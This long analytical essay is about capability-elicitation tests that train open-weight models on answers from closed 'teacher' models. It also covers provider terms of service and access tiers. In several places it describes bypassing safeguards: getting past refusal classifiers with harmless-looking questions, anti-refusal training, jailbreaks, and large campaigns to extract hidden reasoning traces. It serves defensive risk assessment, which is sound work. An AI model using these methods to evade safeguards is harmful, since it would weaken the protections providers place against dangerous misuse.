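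The team also tested a teacher with much stricter protection, a demonstration system from Anthropic that used classifiers to screen for dangerous content. The system had withstood thousands of hours of attempts to break it. It refused 99.92% of the harmless chemistry questions in the original set. With different harmless questions, the team collected 4,035 usable answers, and Llama gained about as much from them as from the answers of Claude 3.6 Sonnet without the classifiers. A provider that judges each answer separately has trouble stopping this, because no single answer is dangerous by itself.

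The team trained Llama on up to 10,000 examples. Its performance was still improving at that point on three of the tasks, but on some others it had levelled off after only 500. Eliciting an ability can take much less data than adding one, so the early plateaus look like elicitation and the continued gains look more like learning.

Kaunismaa and colleagues call the whole process elicitation, but they also write that open models typically lack the scientific knowledge for coherent procedures in this field, which would make at least some of the process teaching. The poor results from the students' own answers also suggest this, because those answers would probably have helped Llama more if it had only needed practice in using what it knew.

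### How reliable are the scores?

In this experiment, another model scored each student's written instructions, but nobody tested whether the instructions work. The grader was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed model from Google, again with its refusals bypassed. It compared each answer with reference answers from other models, one sub-goal at a time. Scores ran from 0 to 8, with 4 meaning the answer was as good as the references.

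The team developed this method because the existing one, which counts technical keywords, missed too many errors. To compare the two, they had GPT-4.1 plant realistic mistakes in good answers. Keyword counting lowered the score for 10.5% of the mistakes, and the new method did so for 50.9%. The new method still missed about half of them, and one wrong step can ruin a chemical procedure, so a student could score well with instructions that would fail in a laboratory.

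Specialists in chemical weapons then judged 120 pairs of answers on four of the eight tasks. The grader chose the same answer as the specialists in 88% of pairs. Keyword counting matched their choice in 75%, hardly more than the 72% from always choosing the longer answer.

The 88% is encouraging, but the answers came from untrained Llama, trained Llama and Claude, so many of the pairs were probably easy to rank. The paper's finer comparisons depend on telling apart students trained on slightly different data, which is harder. With 120 pairs, sampling error alone is about six points in either direction.

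Longer answers tend to win, so a student could also have raised its score by writing more. In all but one experiment, the team controlled for this by asking models for answers of a set length and discarding those that were much too long or short. Length is therefore unlikely to explain the main result.

A student might score higher just because it learned to organise its answers as Claude does, and this is harder to rule out. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the usual teacher and the strong model in the PGR formula, and it also wrote some of the reference answers. But the grader came from a different company, and newer OpenAI teachers also produced better students, so resemblance to Claude probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

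Keyword counting suffers more from this problem, because the keywords came from a Claude model's answers. The team tried both methods on harmless procedures from a chemistry journal whose contents experts had checked. Claude's answers to those tasks contained 82% of the keywords, while the published procedures contained only about 40%, no more than Llama's answers did. In the main experiment, Llama 3.3 70B recovered 61.5% of the gap by keyword counting, but the lower figure of 38.8% is more believable.

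On the same journal tasks, the published procedures scored 4.6 under the comparison method, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2.6 and Llama 0.8. This ranking is reasonable, and it shows that Claude was well short of expert quality. Closing 38.8% of the gap to Claude on those tasks would take Llama from 0.8 to about 1.5, less than a fifth of the way to the published procedures. The paper's main result therefore measures progress towards a 2024 closed model, and an assessor would need a separate standard to judge whether the student had become dangerous.

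A single unusual task can also skew an average over eight. On one task, Llama ended up far ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a PGR of roughly 180%. The paper gives this as an example of what newer teachers make possible. If the 71.1% average for Claude 4 Opus includes that task, the other seven average about 56%.

All the student models are now old. Today's closed teachers are much stronger, but so are today's open-weight models, many of which have had extensive RL for reasoning, unlike Llama 3.3. The exact percentages probably won't hold for a new release, but the finding that a better teacher produces a better student is more likely to hold, as long as the student still has something to learn from the teacher.

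### Hidden reasoning and visible output

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an internal experiment on how cyber capability passes from a teacher to a student, and how much the teacher's exact reasoning traces add. Every training run started from the same pretrained student. The Spanish news site OKDIARIO reports in *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) that the teacher's data came from programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks.

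One student trained on data that included the exact traces. The other, the baseline, trained on what a user of the closed model would normally see: the final responses, summaries of the reasoning and the record of tool use. The difference between them therefore measures the extra benefit of the traces, not the full benefit of having a closed teacher. It could have been small even if both students had learned a great deal from the visible output.

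After SFT, the student trained on exact traces usually did better on cyber benchmarks. OpenAI then trained both students further with RL. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that the lead persisted at higher inference budgets, where the students could use more computing power on a task. OKDIARIO adds that it persisted only at the largest budget OpenAI tested, and that the student trained on visible output did better at lower budgets. Neither news report gives the size of either lead.

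The reversal may have happened because full traces teach a student to reason at length, which would help when it can reason for longer and hurt when it has to stop early. A student trained on summaries may have learned to reason more concisely. It's also possible that RL taught the summary-trained student most of what the other student had learned from full traces. The published accounts don't establish whether either explanation is correct.

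OpenAI concludes that protecting its models' reasoning can limit the transfer of cyber capability. The SFT results and the results at the largest budget support that. The largest budget matters most for a worst-case test because a serious attacker can pay for more computing. For an attacker with less to spend, though, the visible output would have been the better training material in this experiment. OpenAI also has an interest in the conclusion, because it published the study along with an account of its own success in hiding that reasoning.

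An assessor could easily get the ranking wrong here by stopping after SFT or by testing at only one inference budget.

### Why gpt-oss gained nothing from its teacher

In the gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues found that SFT on cyber solutions from an unreleased precursor of o3 didn't improve the student. This experiment differed from the chemistry one in several ways, some of which could each explain the null result on their own, so the apparent contradiction between the two results may not be real.

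The gap between teacher and student is probably the most important factor. On the harmless journal procedures, Llama's score was less than a third of Claude's. gpt-oss was much closer to its teacher. OpenAI's *gpt oss*, a version of the model card, reports that gpt-oss-120b beat the closed model o3-mini on standard benchmarks and came close to o4-mini. If SFT had closed 38.8% of the three-point gap to o3 in the cyber evaluation, the score would have risen by 1.2 points, well within the margin of error. A five-point gain at the same rate would have required a teacher about 13 points ahead.

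So the gpt-oss trial could have produced its null result even if distillation worked exactly as well as it did in chemistry.

The tasks were also scored differently. A chemistry answer can earn more credit with each correct detail the student adds. A capture-the-flag challenge has no partial credit, so a student could learn the first four steps of a five-step attack from its teacher and still score zero. Training on the teacher's successful solutions might also do little to correct gpt-oss's poor working habits, since the teacher may never have got into the situations where gpt-oss went wrong.

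On-policy distillation is one technique that addresses this. The student makes its own attempts, and the teacher scores each word. This normally requires the probabilities the teacher assigns to the student's words, which an outsider can rarely get in full from a closed model.

Another likely reason is that gpt-oss had already been through RL before the trial, and SFT can damage earlier training. *On-Policy Distillation* (Lu, 2025) reports that teaching an internal company assistant new knowledge degraded the behaviour it had learned in post-training, the last stage of training, and that on-policy distillation then restored it. The teacher's solutions could similarly have taught gpt-oss a few useful techniques while disturbing habits it had learned through RL, and the two effects would partly cancel out in the final score.

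A finance test gives some support to the idea that gpt-oss has little to gain from imitation. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) of the company CTGT trained gpt-oss for financial reasoning. A version that learned from its own outputs scored the same as one that learned from a stronger Chinese model. In the chemistry test, by contrast, Llama's own outputs were poor training material.

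CTGT's result is limited evidence for dangerous fields, since CTGT sells AI for finance and the test may have left little room for a better teacher to help. CTGT's trained gpt-oss-120b scored 83.6% on the test, already slightly above Kimi K3's 81.9%.

Yu and colleagues also found that the stronger model's censorship of topics sensitive in China didn't pass to its students. A student can apparently learn a skill from a teacher without adopting the teacher's restrictions, at least when the training data doesn't cover the restricted topics.

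The amount of data may have mattered too. Kaunismaa and colleagues used thousands of answers, and performance on some tasks was still improving at 10,000. The solutions for gpt-oss came from a much smaller set of challenges, though the teacher could have solved each one in several ways. Companies that distil for commercial reasons use far more data. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a small model that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model. The small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

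That is a gain of 31 points, but the student was small and its teacher was far more capable, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the number of examples. The number of examples is also the weakest explanation for the gpt-oss result, because Llama needed only 500 to reach its limit on some chemistry tasks. More solutions of the same kind would have helped gpt-oss only if its teacher could do things that gpt-oss couldn't. The chemistry experiment is therefore a better guide than the gpt-oss trial for a developer whose model is well behind the best closed models, even though it used older models and covered a different subject.

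## Which teacher models should be used, and how can an assessor reach them?

An assessor should usually choose the closed model that is furthest ahead of the student in the field under test, as long as the assumed attacker could query it too. Getting permission to use that model is often harder than choosing it, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all forbid customers from using their services to develop competing models. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists safety testing as an exception. A laboratory with its own frontier model can use that one, but other assessors may have to ask a competitor for permission.

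### What makes a good teacher

A model can rank high overall and still be a poor teacher for a particular skill. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation jointly tested Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning known browser flaws into working attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that although Kimi K3 does well on general benchmarks, it scored 32.2% on this test, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%. An assessor who picked a cyber teacher from a general ranking could miss most of that difference.

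The teacher also has to be clearly better than the student on the same evaluation, with the same tools and number of attempts. Assessors should compare the two after the student's anti-refusal training, because otherwise part of the teacher's lead comes from the student's refusals. In the gpt-oss cyber trial, the lead was probably too small for any gain to show.

An attacker can switch teachers quickly. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes how MiniMax, a Chinese company that was allegedly collecting Claude's outputs on a large scale, moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release. A teacher chosen at the start of a long assessment may be out of date by the time the open-weight model is released, so it makes sense to keep the prompts and be ready to repeat the arm with a newer teacher.

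A teacher with a high test score is also of little use if it won't answer the training prompts. The Decoder suggests this as a reason for Kimi K3's weak cyber results. A US official has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's model Fable, and Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests about cyber offence. A dataset from the public model would therefore contain few advanced examples of cyber offence.

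The explanation is plausible but unproven. China has rejected such allegations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). CNAS also points out that benchmark results can be uneven because a developer put its limited resources into other skills.

An assessor can compare candidate teachers for its own test by sending each one the same sample of harmless prompts and counting the usable answers. A slightly weaker teacher that answers nearly everything may produce a better student than a stronger one that refuses half the prompts.

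### Can a teacher be too strong?

In the chemistry experiment, better teachers produced larger gains, but research on ordinary reasoning tasks is less consistent. *DOPD* (2026) summarises several studies in which a very strong teacher was hard for a limited student to learn from, a problem researchers call the capacity gap. *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a powerful model's answers can depend on subtle multi-step reasoning that a small student can't absorb. A weaker teacher whose answers are closer to the student's own may then work better.

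*TeacherGRPO* (2026) proposes retraining the teacher so that its reasoning is easier for the student to imitate. An outsider can't do that to a closed model, but a laboratory that distils its own model can.

In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) re-examined some of the evidence, which came from experiments where Qwen models of different sizes learned mathematics from a weaker or a stronger teacher. They added the student's score before training, which the earlier researchers had left out, and found that distillation had made the student worse in most cases. The earlier work had therefore largely compared how much each teacher harmed the student. The earlier researchers had also kept only problems that both teachers solved, which removed one of the stronger teacher's main advantages, its solutions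 to problems that the weaker one couldn't solve.

The team then compared a 14-billion-parameter teacher with a 72-billion-parameter one on 15 reasoning tasks. They chose tasks where teachers outscored students by more than 30 percentage points on average, and trained the students on every correct answer each teacher gave. Training consistently helped on 11 of the tasks. On eight of those, the smallest students scored higher with the smaller teacher, but this advantage shrank or reversed as the students got larger. The same pattern appeared on only two of ten tasks when the team compared a teacher that reasons briefly with one that reasons at length. When the teachers' own scores were far apart, the stronger teacher's students did as well or better.

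Kajitsuka and colleagues conclude that the capacity gap exists but doesn't consistently dominate. The gap appeared in eight of 11 tasks, which is high for that conclusion, but most of the results come from single runs on small test sets, and the pattern didn't hold up when the team repeated four of the tasks with three random seeds. The students were also small, some probably far smaller than the open-weight models that need a worst-case test. An assessor with a large student should therefore start with the strongest teacher and consider the capacity gap only if the student fails to improve.

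If the student is small, a pilot with two teachers is worth running. The assessor can train one copy of the student on the strongest model's answers and another on answers from a model closer to the student's level, then continue with whichever copy does better. The pilot should use different questions from the final evaluation, because choosing between the copies on the final questions would favour one that scored well by chance.

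Kajitsuka and colleagues also found that the stronger teacher helped mainly by solving more problems, which gave the student more examples, and less through better reasoning. This is a good reason to include prompts that only the strongest teacher can answer, since a training set of easy problems would remove most of that teacher's advantage.

### Comparing the candidates

The developer's own closed model is the easiest teacher to use, because the developer can record its complete reasoning and needs nobody else's consent. But a rival's model may be better in the relevant field, and a teacher from the same company may have less to add, as may have happened in the gpt-oss trial.

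A rival's public model is closer to what most attackers would use. Its provider can change the model or its filters during the test, so the assessor should record the exact version and the dates of the queries. Using a rival's model also raises the contractual problem.

Some providers may offer approved customers a limited-access version of a model for cyber or biology work. This version may be the strongest teacher in its field and may refuse fewer requests. An ordinary attacker could query it only by getting through the approval process or misusing someone else's account. A result obtained with this teacher therefore describes an attacker with better access, or perhaps an ordinary attacker in a year's time, and the assessor should report it separately from the result for a public model.

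Attackers can also combine teachers. *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models* describes methods that move the student from simpler teachers to stronger ones as it improves. It criticises those methods for not matching the strength of the teacher to the difficulty of each example. An assessor could instead use a different teacher for each type of task, perhaps one for writing code and another for planning a long operation. However, the assessor can't tell from a pooled dataset which teacher caused the gain, and may need permission from every provider. Pooling makes the most sense when single-teacher tests have shown that the teachers are good at different things.

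The assessor should also train a copy of the student on answers from a strong open-weight model. If this copy scores about as high as the copy trained on the closed model's answers, the closed model adds little.

But a small difference wouldn't mean that a closed model's outputs are harmless. CNAS warns that once one developer has absorbed abilities from a closed model, others can freely distil those abilities from that developer's model. So the open teacher might be good partly because it learned from a closed one.

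### What the providers' terms allow

The table summarises the relevant clauses in OpenAI's Services Agreement for business customers, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*.

| Provider | What it prohibits | Exceptions in or attached to the clause |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Using outputs to develop AI models that compete with its products and services | Classifiers and similar models that the customer doesn't distribute; fine-tuning OpenAI's models through its own services |
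| Anthropic | Using the service to train competing AI models, or helping somebody else do so | Uses that Anthropic expressly approves |
| Google | Using the service to develop competing models, or trying to extract or replicate its models | None |

The OpenAI clause comes from the May 2025 version of the agreement. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, shows that a newer version took effect on 1 January 2026, so an assessor needs to check the current wording. ConductAtlas' summary of Google's terms, *Gemini API Terms of Service*, also includes the ban on developing competing models.

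An assessor testing another developer's open-weight model can't rely on OpenAI's exception for fine-tuning. CNAS mentions that OpenAI offers distillation tools to business customers, but under the 2025 agreement the student must be a model that OpenAI provides for customers to customise.

It is reasonable to argue that a student that never leaves the laboratory doesn't compete with anyone, but risky for an assessor to rely on that argument without asking first. Anthropic's *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* allows customers to train tools such as classifiers and summarisers, but prohibits training general-purpose chatbots and models for open-ended text generation. It doesn't distinguish between models that customers release and models they only test. Nearly any student in a distillation arm would be an open-ended text generator. The developer is also about to release another version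 of the same model, which may well compete with Claude.

Anthropic also prohibits helping a third party do what its terms forbid, so hiring a contractor to collect the answers doesn't solve the problem. Using a consumer product doesn't solve it either. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* bar developing competing models and extracting outputs automatically, which would rule out collecting a large training set by script.

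Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* restrict customers to using preview models for "evaluation and testing purposes". It would be a stretch to read this limit on the use of an unfinished product as permission to train another model. Customers also can't show the outputs to a third party without Google's written permission, so an independent evaluator would need that permission to pass a training set to the developer. Google exempts some models from these extra limits, including Gemini 3 Flash on its enterprise platform.

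Breaking the terms can have serious consequences even when the assessor means well. Anthropic can suspend a customer it reasonably believes has broken its restrictions, which could end a test partway through. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, a customer that breaks the restrictions also loses its protection against claims for indirect damages such as lost profits.

### Routes that need an agreement

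The cleanest way to use a rival's model is with written permission, which Anthropic's terms explicitly provide for. The clause on competing models in OpenAI's 2025 agreement does not mention permission. However, a signed order form overrides the agreement where the two conflict, so the companies could agree on an exception in the order form.

A useful agreement would specify the student model and the purpose, limit the number of queries, and require the assessor to secure or delete the trained weights. It should also cover publication, because OpenAI's 2025 agreement requires written permission for public statements about the relationship between the two companies. That could make it hard for an assessor even to name its teacher model.

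A closed provider has commercial reasons to refuse, since the result could help a competitor justify a release. The developer also has reasons not to ask, because the request would reveal its plans and its prompts would show what worries it about the model. But the provider would benefit from learning how much capability gets past its own safeguards. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety evaluations on each other's models, so rivals can agree on access for testing, though training on the outputs would need further agreement.

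An assessor might also join a vetted-access programme, in which a provider checks customers before letting them use a more capable or less restricted model. Approval to use the model for defensive work doesn't include permission to train another model on its answers, unless the programme's contract adds it.

Government institutes may be in a better position. The Decoder reports that the two institutes tested the US closed models with their system-level safeguards disabled, so providers already give them access that the public doesn't get. The reported tests measured the models, and an institute would need its agreements with providers to cover training as well. It could then train the student on its own premises, without showing the teacher's answers to the open-weight developer or the unreleased weights to the provider.

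### Open teachers and public datasets

The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* defines authorised distillation as distillation within one company or from an open-source model with a permissive licence. An open-weight teacher is therefore the obvious choice for an assessor that can't get permission to distil a closed model, as long as the open model's licence allows distillation. CNAS notes that the Allen Institute for AI used distillation to develop its open model, Olmo 3. It also mentions that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, lets users limit their requests to models whose developers permit distillation. Users have to turn on this filter themselves, so it helps assessors who want to comply but doesn't stop an attacker.

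People have also posted datasets of closed models' answers online. An early one was Alpaca, 52,000 examples that Stanford researchers collected from an OpenAI model in 2023. Assessors and attackers can both download such datasets without querying the teacher, so including them in a test is realistic. But they're a weak substitute for a current teacher, because the answers may be years old and mostly about everyday subjects. The assessor also often can't verify which model wrote the answers or whether the dataset includes questions from the final evaluation.

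The legal position is also unclear. OpenAI's 2025 agreement defines outputs as responses to the customer's own inputs and says that responses to other users aren't the customer's, so the ban may not cover a dataset that somebody else made. However, the dataset's publisher may have broken the terms, and the dataset can have its own licence. The Stanford researchers limited Alpaca to non-commercial use partly because of OpenAI's rule against competing models. A developer preparing a commercial release should get legal advice before using such data. It should be even more careful with private conversation logs, which foreign companies have been buying for distillation, according to Tom's Hardware.

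### Would a safe harbour help?

A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who do good-faith research under agreed rules. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue good-faith researchers, and to protect those researchers from losing their accounts.

Both promises would be useful to an assessor, but the proposal is about people who look for flaws in the provider's own system. An assessor running a distillation arm uses that system to find out how dangerous a different company's model could become. To give the assessor much confidence, a safe harbour would have to mention training on outputs explicitly. It could reasonably require the assessor to share the results with the provider and never release the student.

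CNAS proposes a presidential order against adversarial distillation, written narrowly enough to protect legitimate research. The narrow scope might keep an assessor from being sanctioned, but it wouldn't change the assessor's contract with the provider.

### Three assessors, three choices

Under these rules, assessors differ widely in what they can access. CNAS explains that analysts can't directly measure how much Chinese developers have gained from distillation, because they would have to train the original model with and without the teacher's outputs, which requires the model, its training data and the distilled data. A frontier laboratory testing its own open-weight model has everything it needs for this comparison. A developer that makes only open models has the student but may have no lawful access to a strong closed teacher. An independent evaluator may have neither before the release,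 and any findings it makes afterwards come too late to prevent the release.

A frontier laboratory should use its own strongest closed model in each field, counting any it expects to launch soon. For gpt-oss, this would have meant trying ChatGPT Agent instead of o3 as a biology teacher. The laboratory should also use an open-weight teacher from another company, in case its own model and the student have the same weaknesses. If a rival is clearly ahead in the field, the laboratory should also ask that rival for permission to use its model.

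An open-only developer can start with the best open-weight teacher in the field while it asks closed providers for permission. If they all refuse, it should ask a public institute to run the closed-teacher arm, because a test with only an open teacher can seriously underestimate the risk. Suppose a student scores 20% on ExploitBench, and 24% after training on Kimi K3's answers. The student started about 12 points behind Kimi K3 and about 56 points behind the leading US models. If training on a leading US model's answers closed the same share of the larger gap, the student would gain about 18 points instead of four.

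That estimate is very rough. The share may fall as the gap widens. The institutes also measured the US models with safeguards off, so the public versions might not provide the necessary answers. Still, a developer that can't test a closed teacher should leave a wide margin below its danger threshold and state in its assessment that it couldn't run the test.

A public institute should seek agreements with several closed providers and test the same student with the best model from each. It can then report the largest gain without identifying the teacher or depending on any one company's consent. It should also test an open-weight teacher, so that the developer can see how much of the risk would remain if every closed provider blocked attackers.

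## Should the assessor's access match what real attackers can get?

The assessor should match attackers' access in one arm of the test and exceed it in another. Companies have collected millions of answers from the public versions of closed models, and some have also obtained hidden reasoning. No case that Anthropic or OpenAI has described involves a helpful-only teacher. The matched arm estimates the risk at release. But the weights stay available while attackers' access changes, so the developer also needs to know what an attacker with more access could do.

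### What attackers have obtained

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of collecting Claude's answers through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted over 16 million exchanges, of which MiniMax made 13 million, Moonshot 3.4 million and DeepSeek 150,000. Some of DeepSeek's requests had Claude grade answers against a rubric, which made Claude a source of rewards for reinforcement learning.

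The September figures are much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes distillation by seven Chinese laboratories and gives volumes for five of them. The daily averages below are calculated from Anthropic's totals.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
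| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

Many of these exchanges never became training examples. During one ten-day period, Zhipu used most of its traffic to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected. Moonshot forwarded its customers' questions to Claude, presented the answers as Kimi's, and kept at least some of them for training. Alibaba also had Claude help build its training infrastructure. An assessor who took 151 million as the size of a training set would greatly overestimate it.

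Some companies also bought answers. Resellers that give people in China access to Claude often save the conversations and sell them, and Anthropic found such logs in the training data of SenseTime, another Chinese AI company. Anthropic also believes that MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company to collect conversations. Buyers of logs don't need an account that a provider could close, but they only get answers to questions other people asked.

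Other providers have reported smaller numbers. Google counted more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model in one campaign, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning that began in the first week of July 2026. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports that the activity peaked on 24 and 25 July, when more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests that fitted an extraction pattern. That is only about four requests per user. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* says that OpenAI traced related prompts to more than 15,000 users and had stopped the activity by 28 July.

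### Attempts and successes

OpenAI says the 16,000 requests it counted were "not necessarily successful", and it didn't publish a success rate. Google's figure is also a count of requests, so an assessor can't tell from either number how much usable material the attackers obtained.

Anthropic provides better evidence of success. It reports that Alibaba got Claude to write out its reasoning, converted the transcripts into SFT data and used them to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Another laboratory sent more than 12,000 test requests to find which ones would reveal Claude's reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the laboratory then built a larger campaign on the ones that worked.

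In early July, independent researchers also showed that outsiders could recover hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. But Tom's Hardware reports that their attacks stopped working after the providers responded.

All these accounts come from companies with a commercial interest. Moonshot denied in July that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) points out that OpenAI offered no hard evidence when it linked part of the July campaign to people associated with Moonshot. For setting the access level in a test, though, who sent the requests matters less than what the model returned, which providers can see in their own logs. The bigger problem is that providers can only count the distillation they detect, so the real volume is probably higher than the published figure.

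### Companies and small malicious groups

The distillers Anthropic names are large companies that want better commercial models. CNAS (2026) similarly defines adversarial distillation as the unauthorised extraction of capabilities from US systems to develop models for a foreign adversary. The attacker in a worst-case test may instead be a small criminal or terrorist group.

Anthropic's September report also covers criminals, some of whom had good access to Claude. For roughly three weeks, one used an API key stolen from a victim to attack other organisations. But Anthropic describes these criminals using Claude directly, and attributes all the distillation in the report to the seven laboratories.

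A small group may well be able to distil a closed model. The main chemistry experiment by Kaunismaa and colleagues used about 5,000 answers, roughly one thirty-thousandth of the traffic Anthropic observed from Alibaba. Anthropic recognises distillation partly by its high volume and repetitive prompts, so a collection of that size would give a much weaker signal. Small groups may not be trying, or they may be doing it unnoticed.

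Hidden reasoning is harder for small groups to get. Few could send 12,000 test requests and then exploit the results before the provider reacted. They might still benefit from others' work, because a company that trains on extracted reasoning can publish the resulting model, and anyone can then collect that model's reasoning. It isn't clear how much of the original teacher's ability survives this second round of distillation.

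Access also depends on the subject. Before releasing GLM 5.3, Zhipu tried to collect material on cyber offence from Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model at the time. Fable's safeguards spoiled the results, so Zhipu's staff switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's leading model because they judged both models' safeguards weaker. A test arm that matches real attackers in cyber should therefore use the strongest teacher that still gives useful answers, which may not be the strongest model on sale.

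Anthropic has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it doesn't offer to the general public. So far, restricting who can use a model seems to have protected against distillation better than adding safeguards to a public one.

### How much the defences have changed

OpenAI has published the clearest figures on how well its defences work. It reports that automated attackers trying to recover the model's reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54.0% of the time on average against GPT-6 Astra with its original protections, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. When the attackers tried to recover the reasoning for the current request, their success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to Asianet Newsable.

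These improvements are large, about 270-fold and 25-fold, but they come from an internal test with automated attackers. OKDIARIO reports that OpenAI used six attacking models. If each counted equally towards the average, five could have failed every time while the sixth succeeded in 1.2% of its attempts. A real attacker would keep using whatever worked best, as the laboratory in Anthropic's account did, so a method that rarely appears in a test could still be used for a whole campaign.

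Anthropic also claims a reduction, but gives no comparable before-and-after figure. Claude now summarises its reasoning, which Anthropic says makes stolen transcripts less useful for training. The company strengthened its classifiers for detecting extraction with Fable 5 and added further protection for the reasoning itself in Fable 5.1. The closest it comes to a measurement is saying that the vast majority of the 12,000 test requests failed, but even a 1% success rate would have given the laboratory 120 successful requests.

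Both companies also ban accounts. OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for unauthorised distillation, as Asianet Newsable reports.

Providers still have to return useful answers, because that is what customers pay for. OpenAI trains its models to refuse to reveal their hidden reasoning but still explain their solutions to legitimate users, and those explanations are good training material. Providers also can't take back reasoning that someone has already collected. Alibaba's transcripts from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 are as useful for training now as they were in July, regardless of what Anthropic has done to its newer models. An assessor working at the end of 2026 can reasonably assume that new traces from the best closed models are hard to get and that some companies hold large stocks of older ones.

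### Three access tiers

An access tier sets what the teacher returns to the assessor. Three are enough for most tests:

- Tier 1 is the public product with its safeguards on. The assessor gets final answers, summaries of the reasoning and records of tool use, as any customer would.
- Tier 2 adds full reasoning traces. The teacher still refuses whatever it would refuse a customer, but the assessor sees all the reasoning behind the answers it does give.
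- Tier 3 is a helpful-only teacher with full reasoning traces, so neither refusals nor summaries limit what the student can learn from.

On the evidence so far, any determined attacker can probably reach tier 1. Some companies have reached tier 2, at least for a time.

Tier 2 adds the teacher's reasoning traces to tier 1, and tier 3 also removes its refusals. An assessor who runs only tiers 1 and 3 can measure what full access adds but can't tell which restriction was limiting the student. This matters because attackers can get past one restriction without getting past the other. A leak of hidden reasoning wouldn't make the teacher answer dangerous questions, and a jailbreak wouldn't necessarily reveal its reasoning.

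An even higher tier of access would include the teacher's internal probabilities and hidden states, which the Frontier Model Forum notes can be available to authorised distillers. The test can leave this tier out because an attacker would generally need to steal a closed teacher's weights to get both, and would then have little reason to train a weaker student.

Tiers 2 and 3 need the provider's cooperation unless the assessor owns the teacher. An assessor has no good reason to extract traces covertly. Doing so would create a legal problem, and the data would contain only what the provider's defences failed to block at the time, which is a poor basis for an upper bound.

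If no provider agrees, an open-weight teacher can give a rough idea of what better access would add. The assessor can summarise the teacher's full reasoning to imitate tier 1, leave it intact for tier 2, and give the teacher anti-refusal training for tier 3. Suppose a student scores 30 before training and 36, 39 and 42 at the three tiers, so that the gain at tier 3 is twice the gain at tier 1. If the same student gains eight points from a closed teacher at tier 1, a first guess for tier 3 would be a gain of 16 points. The ratio could easily differ for a stronger teacher with stricter safeguards, so this estimate is much weaker than a direct test, but it is still better than assuming that the missing access would add nothing.

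### The argument for matching attackers

A developer deciding whether to release a model wants to know how much harm will follow. Attackers can cause harm only with the tools they have, so the assessor should use the same tools. Any extra access adds capability that no real attacker could obtain, and the exaggerated estimate might lead the developer to withhold a model that would have been useful to many people.

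The starting point is right, but the claim about attackers' tools is only true at the time of the test, because attackers will still have the weights when their access to teacher models improves.

The argument also assumes that the assessor knows what access attackers have. In June 2026, an assessor who relied on what providers said customers could see would have chosen tier 1, because Claude's full reasoning was supposed to be hidden. But Alibaba was collecting that reasoning at about the same time, and Anthropic didn't publish its account until September. An arm that matches the latest published cases is therefore likely to be a few months behind what attackers can get.

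Matching does have one practical advantage. If every competitive open-weight model would cross the danger threshold with a helpful-only teacher, a tier 3 result doesn't help a developer decide whether its own release is more dangerous than the others, but a tier 1 result may.

### The argument for going further

The argument for giving the assessor more access than attackers have is that nobody can recall published weights. While the model is still useful, a safeguard may fail, reasoning traces may leak, or a provider may release a better teacher. If more access never makes the student less capable, a model that stays below the threshold at tier 3 will stay below it whatever access attackers later gain.

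The premises that weights are permanent and that access can improve are hard to dispute, but the premise that more access gives a higher score is weak. In OpenAI's cyber experiment, the student trained on visible output did better than the student trained on full traces when both had less computing power to use on a task. A tier 3 score may therefore not be the highest. The assessor also has to run the lower tiers and take the best score at each inference budget to get close to an upper bound.

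Tier 3 tests also don't fully account for better teachers released later. In the chemistry experiment, harmless answers from Claude 4 Opus helped the student more than openly harmful answers from the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so next year's public product may teach a student more than this year's model does with its refusals removed. The tier 3 result covers a leak or jailbreak of the tested teacher, but an assessor has to deal with later teachers separately.

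Even so, I think the argument for going further is the stronger one for open weights. A developer that was too cautious can still release the model when the evidence improves, but it can't take back a model it released too soon.

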